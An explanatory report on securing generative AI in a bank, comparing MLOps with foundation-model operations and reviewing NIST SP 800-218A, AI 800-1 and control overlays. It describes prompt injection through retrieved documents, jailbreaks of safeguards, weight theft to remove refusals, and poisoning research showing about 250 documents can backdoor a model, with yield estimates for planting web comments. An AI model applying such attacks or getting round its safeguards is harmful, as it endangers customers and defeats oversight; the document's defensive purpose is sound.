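# Lifecycle controls for generative AI and foundation models: secure development, evaluation, access control and misuse monitoring

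## How foundation models differ from predictive models in operation

MLOps (machine learning operations) is a set of practices and tools for building, releasing, monitoring and updating machine-learning models in a repeatable way. It grew out of DevOps, a movement that began around 2008 to get the people who write software and the people who keep it running to work more closely together. In *Machine Learning Operations (MLOps)*, Kreuzberger, Kühl and Hirschl (2022) derived a definition of MLOps and nine principles from 27 articles, 11 tools and eight expert interviews. Many machine-learning projects at the time never got past the prototype, and data scientists still did much of the work by hand.

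Their architecture suits a predictive model, which is trained for one defined task and returns a label, a score or a number. A foundation model learns from broad data, and people can then adapt or instruct it to do many tasks. The large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots are a familiar example. An imaginary bank that runs one of each shows which of the older practices still apply to foundation models.

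### The MLOps cycle: a fraud-scoring model

Suppose a bank uses a predictive model to check card payments for fraud. The model gives each payment a score between 0 and 1, and the bank holds any payment that scores above a set threshold until the customer confirms it.

The bank first gathers two years of past payments and marks each one as fraudulent or honest, which it can do because customers dispute charges they did not make. Kreuzberger and colleagues treat such labels as mandatory for supervised learning, which trains a model on examples with known answers. The team then stores the whole set under a version number. This data versioning lets engineers trace a fault, such as the model holding every payment from one city, back to the exact records used in training.

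A training pipeline extracts and cleans the data, computes features such as the size of a payment relative to the customer's usual spending, trains the model and checks the result, always in that order. It logs the code version, data version, settings and scores at each step. These logs let a colleague repeat the run, so the bank does not depend on one person's memory.

Before release, the team tests the model on held-out data, which are payments not used in training. They count the frauds the model catches and the honest payments it wrongly holds. A model that only memorized its training examples would do badly on this test. A stricter test uses payments from a later period than the training set, because fraud changes over time.

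A model that passes goes into the model registry, a central store that keeps each trained model with its metadata and status, such as "staging" or "production". The registry helps prevent the wrong version from reaching customers and gives the bank a known earlier version to go back to. Deployment software picks up a model only after its status changes to "production", then packages it with the code that serves it, tests the package and puts it live.

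From then on the main danger is drift, a change in the incoming data that makes the model's training out of date. For example, fraudsters may switch from stolen card numbers to fake parcel fees. Monitoring compares new payments with the training data and tracks accuracy as disputes come in. When a measure crosses its threshold, the system starts retraining on newer data. Retraining can also run on a schedule or start when new data arrives, and each round includes another evaluation.

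American bank supervisors describe much the same controls in different terms. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, covers tests on unseen and later data, comparison of outputs with real outcomes, and ongoing monitoring. The guidance is not enforceable. Banks use this framework to govern fraud detection, among other uses, according to *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece in American Banker.

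### The same bank builds an assistant

The bank now wants an assistant in its app that answers customers' questions and can freeze a lost card. According to the survey *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics* (2026), teams that work with language models usually start from a pre-trained one and need diverse, representative data more than a large volume of it. The bank rents access to another company's foundation model instead of training one from scratch, and adapts it in four ways.

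- **Fine-tuning** is further training on a smaller set of examples, here a few thousand good replies by human staff. It changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.
- A **system prompt** is standing text that the bank places ahead of every conversation, for instance an instruction to discuss only the bank's own products. The weights stay as they were.
- **Retrieval** is a search over the bank's documents. The software pastes the best-matching passages into the model's input, so that an answer about overdraft fees can draw on the current price list.
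- An **agent** is a model connected to tools, which chooses its own next step. This is the part that looks up a balance or freezes a card.

Most components of a foundation model system can change without a training run. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) points out that engineers often revise a prompt, a retrieval corpus or the wiring of an agent. A registry that tracks only model versions would show no change if somebody rewrote the system prompt and altered every answer, so prompts and document collections need version numbers too. *RAGOps* (2025) found that existing work gave little support for observing the retrieval step.

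The bank's two systems also fall under different supervisory documents. A footnote in the Federal Reserve guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving". The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, repeated the exclusion in its own notice, *Model Risk Management* (2026), and announced a planned request for information on banks' use of AI. In November 2026 it issued a separate 16-component framework for examiners. The framework creates no new requirements, according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*.

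### Assumptions that stop holding

The fraud model has one fixed task, whereas a customer can ask the assistant about overdraft fees, then about divorce law, then for a letter that sounds as if the bank had written it. This makes held-out testing much less informative for the assistant. Last month's payments represent next month's fairly well, but no collection of past questions represents everything that people may ask. The Federal Reserve guidance recommends extra analysis before a bank extends a model beyond its original use, but customers extend the assistant's use whenever they type a new kind of request.

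A predictive model's output can be checked against a label. For example, a bank eventually learns from disputed charges whether a payment was fraudulent. A generative assistant's reply to a worried customer has no single right version, and the bank cares about its tone and safety as well as its facts. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an industry body for open-source cloud software, describes such output as far harder to score than output with a clear accuracy figure. Engineers use benchmark suites, measures of invented facts, and a second language model that grades the first one's replies, though the grader can also be wrong. This makes it harder to measure accuracy and retrain automatically, because there is often no agreed figure whose decline could trigger retraining. Some of the assistant's work still has a right answer, such as the amount of a fee, and the bank can check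 that part against the correct answer.

When a bank trains its own fraud model, its registry records the data and code behind each version. When it rents a foundation model, it may know little more than the model's name and version number. Even the company that trained the model may lack a full record, because the final weights exist only after training and fine-tuning, and much of that process is hard to track. The bank also can't order retraining. It can rewrite the prompt, change the documents the assistant uses, or fine-tune the model if the supplier allows, but the supplier may alter the underlying model. Banks also buy predictive models from vendors, often without seeing the code or data, but they can test a purchased fraud model on their own labelled payments and count its mistakes. With an assistant built on a rented model, the bank lacks the training history and, for much of the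 work, the labels needed for such a test.

A predictive model keeps data separate from instructions, whereas an assistant built on a foundation model receives the system prompt, the customer's question and any retrieved documents all as text. A fraudster can choose the amounts, times and codes in a payment record to mislead a fraud model, but cannot use them to change its task. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a blurred boundary between system code and system data, and identifies plain human language as part of the difficulty. The blurred boundary allows prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in content that it reads. It also weakens the division of work between code review and data validation.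 Reviewers inspect the software before release, and format checks confirm that an amount is a number, but a sentence in a retrieved document can pass every format check and still change what the assistant does.

**Authorized users can still misuse the model.** Access control keeps outsiders away from the fraud model, and the few staff who can query it get back a score. The assistant, by contrast, is used by customers with valid logins. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) classes end users as possible attackers because they hold legitimate credentials and work through the approved interface, past the defences that stop an outsider. A login doesn't show what a customer intends to do with the model, so the relevant controls are input checks, output filters and limits on what the assistant may do. Examiners also want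 to know whether AI tools themselves can go beyond what they are meant to do or access, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

### Error, attack and misuse

Three things can go wrong with either system, and everyday talk of "AI risk" does not distinguish between them. Model error is a wrong output that nobody intended. An attack on the model is an attempt to corrupt, deceive or steal it. Misuse is using a working model to cause harm.

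| Risk | Who means harm | In the fraud model | In the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | Nobody | It holds an honest holiday purchase | It quotes last year's overdraft fee |
| Attack on the model | Someone working against the model or its owner | A criminal shapes payments to score just below the threshold | A hidden instruction in a document redirects the assistant |
| Misuse of the model | Someone whom the model serves | An employee uses scores to learn which thefts would pass | A customer has it write scam messages in the bank's style |

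Predictive models already faced attacks before foundation models came into use. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a security framework for the whole MLOps lifecycle, identifies two prominent threats to them: data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the training data, and adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause a wrong prediction. Predictive models could also be misused, but a model that writes text and code on request is far more useful to a person with bad intentions than one that returns only a score.

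The three categories need to be kept apart because a remedy for one can leave another untouched or make it worse. Better accuracy reduces error but also makes the model more helpful to a scammer. A digital signature on the weights can reveal tampering, but it does not stop an untampered model from drafting the scam. The categories do overlap in practice. A customer who tricks the assistant into answering a request it would otherwise refuse is attacking its safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from giving harmful help, in order to misuse it. The word "misused" can also cause confusion in banking, because the Federal Reserve guidance applies it to a sound model used for an unsuitable purpose, with no malicious user involved.

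### Dual-use foundation models

How much harm misuse can do depends on what the model can do, and a rented general-purpose model can do far more than banking. US policy calls the most worrying cases dual-use foundation models, a term Booth and colleagues define using a 2023 executive order. Such a model is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (it learns by predicting parts of the data, without human labels), works across a wide range of contexts and has at least tens of billions of parameters. It must also perform at a high level, or be easy to modify to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy or public health and safety. The definition gives three examples: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery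 and exploitation of software flaws; and evading human control by deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against those uses.

The definition contains a size test and a capability test, and a model has to meet both. One objection to the size test is that only capability affects the harm a model can do. A model with eight billion parameters that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would fall outside the definition, though it could do as much harm as a larger model with the same capability. The size test is practical because a developer knows the parameter count before any evaluation begins, while finding out what a model can do takes skilled and expensive testing. That justifies using size to sort models at first, but not ignoring a small model once tests have shown a dangerous capability. For choosing controls, the sounder definition is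 a foundation model that has, or could easily be given, capabilities that pose serious risks to security or public safety.

The risk an AI system poses to a bank depends on both its capability and the powers the bank grants it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), relays an OCC example in which a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions might pose more risk than a sophisticated model confined to internal drafting.

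### Producers and acquirers

The bank did not build the model on which its assistant depends, so the controls have to fall on more than one organization. Booth and colleagues address their guidance to three:

- An **AI model producer** develops its own generative AI or dual-use foundation model.
- An **AI system producer** develops software that uses such a model.
- An **AI system acquirer** obtains a product or service that uses one or more AI systems.

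The bank is a system producer when it builds the assistant on a rented model. It would be an acquirer if it bought a finished assistant from a software firm. NIST counts fine-tuning as part of model development, so a bank that fine-tunes the model takes on some of a model producer's work. The roles describe what an organization does in a given project, and one company can hold several at once.

### A new discipline or an extension of MLOps

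Practitioners call the adapted practices LLMOps, but they disagree about how separate it should be from MLOps. Batzolis and colleagues find existing MLOps frameworks too coarse for work such as prompt engineering and alignment, the training that shapes a model's behaviour toward human preferences and safety limits. Their lifecycle model gives LLMOps its own 12-stage pillar. *RAGOps* likewise describes language models in production as exposing the limits of MLOps. Some authors use the broader term FMOps to include foundation models that handle images, video or speech.

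CNCF rejects the idea that LLMOps is MLOps with a new label, but it sees a danger in running the two separately. Many companies already use one set of tools for ordinary software and another for machine learning. A third set, for prompts and document stores, could develop without the knowledge of the people responsible for governance. CNCF recommends supporting language-model work on the same internal platform as everything else, with the same approvals and audit trail. NIST favors extending MLOps. Booth and colleagues write that their practices can be integrated into it, within the pipelines that already build and release software.

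The two camps disagree mostly about team structure and tools, since both want versioned prompts, new kinds of evaluation and closer monitoring. Neither settles the dispute with data, as Batzolis and colleagues derived their model by analysis and report no new empirical findings, and CNCF bases its argument on earlier disputes between software and machine-learning teams. For the imaginary bank, extension looks like the better starting point, because its registry, release pipeline and logs can all hold the assistant's parts once the bank decides to include them. The bank will have to build a new control for misuse, however, because it has none to extend. The nine principles that Kreuzberger and colleagues set out in 2022 cover areas such as automation, reproducibility, versioning and monitoring, but none deals with what a permitted user intends to do with the model.

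## What NIST SP 800-218A adds, and where it stops

NIST SP 800-218A, by Booth and colleagues, sets out the roles of producer and acquirer. NIST published it in July 2024 as a supplement to its Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), a general set of practices for writing software with fewer security flaws. The supplement makes little sense without the framework, because most of its entries add to tasks already in the framework.

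### The four groups of the SSDF

NIST based the SSDF on practice documents from industry bodies such as OWASP, which catalogues common software vulnerabilities. Version 1.1 came out in February 2022. On the project page, NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework*, the practices fall into four groups. For the bank's own software they would mean roughly this:

- Prepare the Organization (PO): the bank writes down its security requirements, makes named people responsible for them, trains those people and protects the computers on which they build software.
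- Protect the Software (PS): it limits who can read or change the code, and keeps a safe copy of every release.
- Produce Well-Secured Software (PW): it considers likely attacks at the design stage, checks the components it buys, reviews its code and tests the result.
- Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV): it looks for flaws that remain after release, repairs them and works out what caused them.

Each practice has a code and one or more tasks. For example, PS.1 is the practice of protecting code from tampering, and PS.1.1 is its first task. The practices describe results, and organizations choose their own tools to achieve them.

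### How the profile amends the framework

SP 800-218A is a community profile, NIST's term for a set of SSDF practices and tasks with additions for one use. It keeps the SSDF's wording except where a tag marks a practice or task as modified or new. It also gives each task a suggested priority. High means the task is critically important to secure model development compared with other tasks. Medium means it directly supports secure model development, and Low means it is useful but generally no more important than most other tasks. Of the 48 tasks, 21 are High, 22 are Medium and five are Low. Organizations may use these ratings as a starting point for assigning their own.

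The additions are short numbered items. R marks something the organization should do (a recommendation), C marks something it should think about doing (a consideration), and N marks a note that only gives information.

Task PS.1.1 shows how the profile adds to the SSDF. The SSDF task is to store all forms of code so that only authorized people, tools and services have access. The profile keeps that text, rates the task high priority, and adds four recommendations and two considerations. PS.1.1.R4 is to permit only indirect access to model weights, so that engineers could query a model through a service but could not open or copy the file. PS.1.1.C1 is to consider preventing all human access to the weights. An organization can consider C1, reject it because its engineers need to examine a faulty model, and still follow the profile.

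Ten of the 48 tasks have no AI-specific items, so the reader has to go back to SSDF 1.1 for those. One of the ten, rated High priority, is a design review by a qualified person who was not involved in the design.

### The six new tasks

SP 800-218A tags six tasks as "Not part of SSDF 1.1". Three of them belong to PW.3, a new practice. In the table, "aligning data" means the examples used in alignment training. Provenance is the record of where something came from and what people did to it.

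| Task | Priority | What the organization does | Detail in the attached items |
|---|---|---|---|
| PO.5.3 | High | Continuously monitors how software runs and behaves in development environments, to find suspicious activity | Tools raise an alert when activity involving a model passes a risk threshold |
| PS.1.2 | High | Protects training, testing, fine-tuning and aligning data from unauthorized access and change | It monitors the integrity of all this data, and the confidentiality of whatever is not public |
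| PS.1.3 | High | Protects model weights and configuration parameters from unauthorized access and change | It keeps them apart from the data and adds measures such as encryption in proportion to the risk |
| PW.3.1 | High | Analyzes data for signs of poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering before use | Methods include anomaly detection, filtering and fact-checking, perhaps with a person examining the data |
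| PW.3.2 | Medium | Tracks the provenance of data where it is known, and documents which data have no known provenance | A note accepts that verification is sometimes impossible |
| PW.3.3 | Medium | Includes adversarial samples in training and testing data | It tests the samples and puts guardrails on their use |

Five of the six new tasks concern data or weights. In ordinary software, an attacker who wants to change what a program does usually has to change its code, which a reviewer can read. A model's behaviour also depends on its training data and on its weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training. No reviewer can tell what a model will do by reading its weights, so the new tasks include protecting the weights from tampering and checking the data before training.

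A developer can train a model on text of entirely unknown origin and still complete task PW.3.2 by documenting that the origin is unknown. That standard is realistic for models trained on huge collections of web text, and the record helps investigators later. But the record gives a buyer of the model no assurance that the data were clean.

### Additions to existing tasks

Some of the profile's more useful material is under existing tasks. One recommendation under PS.1.1, for example, is to store reward models separately from AI models and data. A reward model scores another model's answers during training, and the training process adjusts that model's weights to favor answers that score well. Booth and colleagues give no reason for the separation, but a likely one is that someone who can alter the scores can change what the model learns without directly editing its weights or training examples.

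Task PW.4.4 already called for verifying software components from other suppliers. The profile extends it to acquired models and the parts that come with them, including datasets, reward models and adaptation layers. The organization should verify their integrity, provenance and security, then scan and thoroughly test them for vulnerabilities and malicious content before use. The bank could do this with a model file it downloaded, but with a rented model it has no file to scan and can only test the model's answers.

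Under PW.8.2, organizations should retest a model when they retrain it or add new data sources. These triggers fit a fraud model well. For the assistant, a new collection of documents arguably counts as a new data source, but a rewritten system prompt meets neither condition. A bank that follows the profile should therefore also retest whenever the system prompt changes or the supplier changes the model version.

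Two items cover logging. PW.5.1.R2 recommends logging, analyzing and validating all inputs and outputs, and sanitizing or dropping those with problems. RV.1.1.R1 recommends logging, monitoring and analyzing them for possible security and performance issues. These checks would catch a customer who sends text designed to crash the assistant. They might well miss a customer who asks for a persuasive letter and sends it to pensioners as a scam, because the system would be secure and performing well. The evidence would be in the logs, but the staff reading them would be looking for security and performance issues.

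The profile also recommends, under RV.2.2, that organizations set criteria for when to stop using a model and when to roll back to an earlier version and its components. They should account for the time and cost of rebuilding a model, which can far exceed those of an ordinary software repair. A further consideration is being ready to stop using a model at any moment and continue by other means. For the bank's assistant, that could mean sending customers to human staff.

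SP 800-218A gives RV.2.2, which covers the rollback plan, a High priority, but gives PS.3.1, which covers archiving each release, a Low one. These ratings are inconsistent because a bank cannot roll back to a version it did not keep. A bank should therefore rate the archive at least as high as the rollback plan.

### One task as pipeline checks

The profile gives little guidance on how to carry out a task. For example, PS.1.3 covers protecting weights and configuration parameters but leaves readers to work out much of how to do it.

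Suppose the bank replaces its rented model with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and fine-tunes it on its own servers using past replies by its staff. The bank is now responsible for protecting the resulting weights, which may contain memorized customer details. PS.1.3 has four recommendations, which the bank's engineers could turn into checks like these.

| Recommendation | Check in the pipeline | Evidence it leaves |
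|---|---|---|
| R1: keep weights and configuration parameters separate from the data | After every change to storage settings, a script confirms that weights and training data are in different stores and that no account can write to both | A dated report naming the stores and the accounts with access |
| R2: continuously monitor integrity and, for closed models, confidentiality | Every hour, a job recomputes the hash of the stored weights and settings and compares it with the registry; another job flags unusual downloads | A log of hashes and times, and the name of the person who dealt with each alert |
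| R3: restrict access by least privilege | Every week, a script compares the accounts that can reach the weights with an approved list and removes any others | Both lists, the removals and the approver's name |
| R4: add cybersecurity measures in proportion to the risk | Deployment software refuses weights without a valid signature from the training pipeline; two people must approve any export of the weights | The signature, the result of the check and both approvals |

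A hash is a short string computed from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different string. A digital signature also shows who approved the file, because only the holder of a secret key can create it. Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task needs.

The bank can make the signature check a release gate, a point in the pipeline that a model passes only if the required evidence meets stated criteria. It should also keep the logs where the pipeline's administrators cannot edit them, since a dishonest administrator could otherwise change both the weights and the logs.

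These checks can show that the weights in production are the ones the bank's pipeline produced, but not that they are safe. If somebody poisoned the staff replies before fine-tuning, the pipeline would sign the poisoned weights and every later hash would match. PW.3.1 covers that danger, which is one reason to treat the new tasks as a set. While the bank rents its model, it cannot run these checks on the supplier's weights and has to rely on evidence from the supplier.

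### Limits of the document

The profile covers model development: finding data, designing, training, fine-tuning and evaluating models, and building them into other software. Booth and colleagues exclude the deployment and operation of AI systems, as well as most of data governance. The boundary is blurred in places. For example, following RV.1.1 means logging inputs and outputs while a system is running. But a bank will find only scattered items on how to run an assistant from day to day.

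The profile also covers only cybersecurity risk, and Booth and colleagues list data privacy, intellectual property and bias among the risks that organizations must manage by other means. They describe it as a starting point for a risk-based approach and explicitly not as a checklist, so an organization may adapt or omit items that don't suit its case. This flexibility is sensible because the guidance is meant for both frontier laboratories and regional banks, and a fixed list would burden the bank and might still be too weak for the laboratory. But it also means that a supplier with air-gapped servers and one with only a password policy could both truthfully claim to follow SP 800-218A, so the claim gives a customer very little information.

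Implementation examples would narrow that range. The SSDF gives examples for its own tasks, and Booth and colleagues refer readers to those, but the AI-specific items have none. NIST was considering adding a column of examples in a future version. The profile also contains no measurements of how much its practices reduce successful attacks. NIST drew it up from earlier standards, its own research and a workshop in January 2024, so its authority comes from expert agreement.

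For a foundation model, the largest gap in the profile is that its examples of threats do not cover a customer who uses a working model to harm somebody else. Task PW.1.1 lists threats that an organization should include in its risk modelling, including poisoned training data, malicious code in inputs and outputs, prompts that overload the system, supply chain attacks, leaks of information, theft of weights and badly configured data pipelines. All of these harm the model, its data or the system around it. A note under RV.1.1 also defines "users" as the AI system producers and acquirers who use a model, which leaves out the individuals who type the questions.

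The profile addresses misuse in part. Its introduction mentions queries crafted to produce objectionable output, and its suggested tests include red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Protecting weights also helps prevent misuse, because a thief can run a stolen model without the supplier's filters and retrain it to drop its refusals. But these measures leave out the most common way to reach a model, opening an account.

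### NIST AI 800-1 and the risk of misuse

NIST wrote a separate document for people who turn a model to harm. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), known by its number AI 800-1, is the second public draft of guidelines from the US AI Safety Institute. That body is part of NIST and now has the name CAISSI, after a period as CAISI. The guidelines are voluntary, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the notice that accompanied the draft. They have seven objectives, which follow a model from planning to use:

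1. Anticipate misuse. Before development, the company considers who might misuse the model and how, and estimates what the model will be able to do.
2. Plan how to manage the risk. It decides how much misuse risk it will accept, and what it will do if the model comes close to that limit.
3. Manage the risk of theft. It protects the model in proportion to the harm that a thief could do with it.
4. Measure the risk of misuse. It tests the model's dangerous capabilities and how well its safeguards hold when people try to get past them.
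5. Manage the risk before deployment. It adds safeguards that match the measured risk, and releases the model only if the risk that remains is acceptable.
6. Collect and respond to information about misuse after deployment. It watches for harmful use and acts on what it finds.
7. Be open about misuse risk. It gives outsiders appropriate information about the risk and about how it manages it.

AI 800-1 overlaps with SP 800-218A mostly in its third objective, much of which PS.1.3 would cover. Both documents include testing, but for different purposes. A team following PW.8.2 looks for vulnerabilities in the model, whereas a team measuring misuse risk might ask whether the model could help a novice break into a hospital's network. A model can pass the first test and still give the novice that help. AI 800-1 also has a separate objective for use after release, which SP 800-218A leaves out of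 scope.

AI 800-1 helps the bank less directly than this comparison suggests, because it addresses dual-use foundation models and so chiefly the companies that develop the most capable ones. A bank's assistant is more likely to help someone write scam letters than build weapons, and the bank has no say in how the supplier trains its model. The bank can still follow the same order of steps. It can list the ways customers might misuse the assistant, decide what it will not accept, test for that before release and monitor for it afterwards.

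### Comments on the drafts

NIST released the first draft of AI 800-1 in July 2024, and trade associations, advocacy groups and research institutes commented on it. SIIA, a software trade association, wanted NIST to recognize the limits of current methods for measuring misuse risk. It suggested that NIST give technical guidance where such guidance exists and label the remaining practices "aspirational". It also objected that the draft treated dual-use models as uniform.

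SIIA's point about measurement is a strong criticism of the second objective. A company that says it will accept only so much risk needs some way to tell when it has reached that amount, and an arbitrary number would give false comfort. The criticism is weaker for the sixth objective, since a company can suspend an account that is writing malware without first calculating the probability of misuse. Companies could also read an "aspirational" label as permission to do nothing until the science improves.

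NIST revised the text in response to such comments. The second draft has an appendix on measuring misuse risk and others that apply the guidelines to cyber risk and to chemical and biological risk. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research bodies that favours open AI development, reports that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy praised the expanded guidance for actors across the AI supply chain and the greater detail on timelines. Both groups had an interest in reporting that NIST had listened to them. Still, the supply-chain guidance addresses a real weakness, since the company that develops a model often doesn't see how people use it.

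*National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's tracker of digital regulation, records no step after consultation on the second draft closed on March 15, 2025. Nineteen months later, a NIST project page still referred to the guidelines as "Draft NIST AI 800-1". The US government's general guidance on misuse therefore remains unfinished, while its guidance on securing model development has been final since July 2024.

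### Changes since July 2024

SP 800-218A and AI 800-1 both stem from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order directed NIST to write a companion to the SSDF for generative AI and dual-use foundation models. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, five days after NIST released the second draft of AI 800-1.

The revocation did not withdraw SP 800-218A. In April 2026, NIST still described it as finalized, and the agenda in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop Slides* (2026) lists the SSDF AI profile among the agency's AI and cybersecurity projects. Companies outside government could always choose whether to follow it, so their legal position has changed little. But the revocation removed the presidential instruction that gave NIST a reason to write the profile and might have given the agency a reason to keep it current.

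The framework that SP 800-218A builds on is also changing. NIST released a draft of *SSDF Version 1.2* on December 17, 2025, under a different executive order, 14306. In slides on the update, NIST describes two new practices. PO.6 is a plan for continuously improving security processes. PS.4 covers robust and reliable updates, which suppliers should test, deliver responsibly and preferably let customers control.

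The supplier can already change the rented model while the bank's assistant is running on it, and PS.4 would help with this. If the bank could stay on a fixed version until it had repeated its own tests, an update would no longer take it by surprise. However, SP 800-218A amends version 1.1, so it has no AI-specific items for PS.4, and readers have to work out for themselves what a "reliable" model update would be. NIST planned to finish version 1.2 by March 31, 2026, but on April 13 its project page still listed version 1.1 as final.

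A third document, the Cyber AI Profile, is written from the perspective of organizations that use AI. It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a general guide to managing cyber risk, to the security of AI systems, the use of AI in cyber defence and protection against attackers who use AI. NIST published a preliminary draft on December 16, 2025, and the National Law Review noted that it would review comments before releasing an initial public draft. The profile covers the operation of AI systems, which SP 800-218A does not, but it is a cybersecurity document and does not replace AI 800-1 on misuse.

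### Separate overlays for predictive and generative AI

More detailed instructions may come from NIST's control overlays. An overlay selects controls from SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security and privacy controls, and adjusts them for one kind of technology. Many organizations already use SP 800-53. NIST proposed a set of overlays for AI in August 2025 under the name COSAiS. The project is now called COSIS because an executive order of September 29, 2026 told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The renaming has not altered earlier publications, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*.

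The project has five use cases. Two cover single and multiple AI agents, and one is for AI developers. The other two match the bank's systems. One covers using and fine-tuning predictive AI, such as the fraud model, and the other covers adapting and using generative AI, such as the assistant. NIST is much further along with the predictive case. In January 2026, it published an annotated outline with 11 worked examples of controls for predictive AI and a list of 48 further candidates (NIST, 2026). For generative AI, *COSAiS Use Cases* gives only a short statement of purpose, which describes systems that create new content in response to users' prompts. The two overlays can't be properly compared until there is a generative one, but the predictive outline already shows which controls the bank could reuse for the assistant.

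Several of these controls would transfer to generative AI with little change. Under the least-privilege control, organizations consider giving training pipelines, inference services and monitoring agents their own identities instead of shared accounts, and restrict each service account to the specific datasets, model files and computing resources it needs. The impact-analysis control is based on the observation that a minor configuration change can greatly alter a model's behaviour. NIST is referring to predictive models, but the observation applies at least as well to changes in a system prompt.

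Other controls depend on the narrowness of a predictive model. Under one, the organization defines quality metrics, and NIST expects a model to meet them before it goes into use. The bank can set such a metric for fraud, such as the share of frauds the model must catch, but it has no agreed figure for much of the assistant's work. Under another control, software checks incoming data for system-level commands, much as it checks for SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in a form field. A payment record should not contain a command, so any command found there is suspicious. The assistant, however, routinely receives instructions in plain language, and a filter has no fixed grammar for telling a hostile instruction from an ordinary request. A third possible control would restrict inputs to trusted sources and approved formats, which suits payment records but would block most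 of what customers write.

In the predictive outline, NIST also assumes that the organization already has a cybersecurity program and has implemented the catalogue's baseline controls for moderate-impact systems. This is plausible for a large bank. A small firm that builds an assistant on a rented model would have to do that work first, or it would be adding AI-specific controls to a system that lacks the basic ones.

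In January NIST planned to release a draft of the overlay for predictive AI by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June) and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. On October 20, 2026, the project page still had only the concept paper and the January outline. Every proposed overlay aims to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users, so the one for generative AI could have the same gap on misuse as SP 800-218A. If NIST closes that gap, it will most likely do so in the overlay for developers, where it proposes to map the controls in SP 800-53 to the practices in both SP 800-218A and the draft of AI 800-1, "resources pending".

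## Checking the origin and integrity of data and acquired models

A dataset or weights file has integrity if nobody has altered it since a known point, and provenance if its history is recorded. It is trustworthy if it behaves well in use.

Verifying a model's integrity doesn't establish where it came from, or whether it is trustworthy even if its origin is known. If an anonymous user uploads a model with its hash, the bank can confirm that its download matches the upload but may still not know who trained the model or on what data. If a well-known company publishes the full history of a model trained partly on a crawl of the public web, the model may still have learned something harmful from a page that nobody at the company read.

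SP 800-218A recommends that organizations check data and acquired models before use, but it covers file formats, signing and scanning in only about a line each. The details have to come from engineering practice and from experiments on how attacks work.

### Why foundation models are harder to check

Training data is harder to check for a foundation model than for a fraud model trained on a bank's own payment records, which have a fixed format and a known source. A foundation model learns from an enormous amount of text, much of it written by strangers, and free text has no fixed format that would expose a false entry.

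Strangers can also add text to websites they don't own. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text planted in comment sections would end up in a training set. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. When they simulated planted comments on such pages, 71.9% survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying the three figures gives an overall success rate of about 0.13% per page. To get 250 poisoned documents into the training set, an attacker would therefore have to try a little under 200,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting.

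That estimate comes from one openly published set of filters, used to build the Dolma 3 training collection, and the team posted nothing on real websites. Bot protections on some sites would lower the figure. Even so, 0.13% of documents is more than all of Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3.

A bank that downloads a finished model usually receives the weights without the training data, so it can't run any of the data checks available to the company that trained it.

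### The 250-document experiment

Data poisoning can create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Earlier research usually assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data. That would make larger models harder to poison, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more poisoned text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and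 double that amount. They randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set.

Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. To measure this, the team compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and gibberish scores very high. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged.

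The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200, but with 100 it failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and only 0.00016% for the largest model, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

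Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. This matters to the bank, which may fine-tune on a few thousand examples and could easily overlook a small batch of bad ones.

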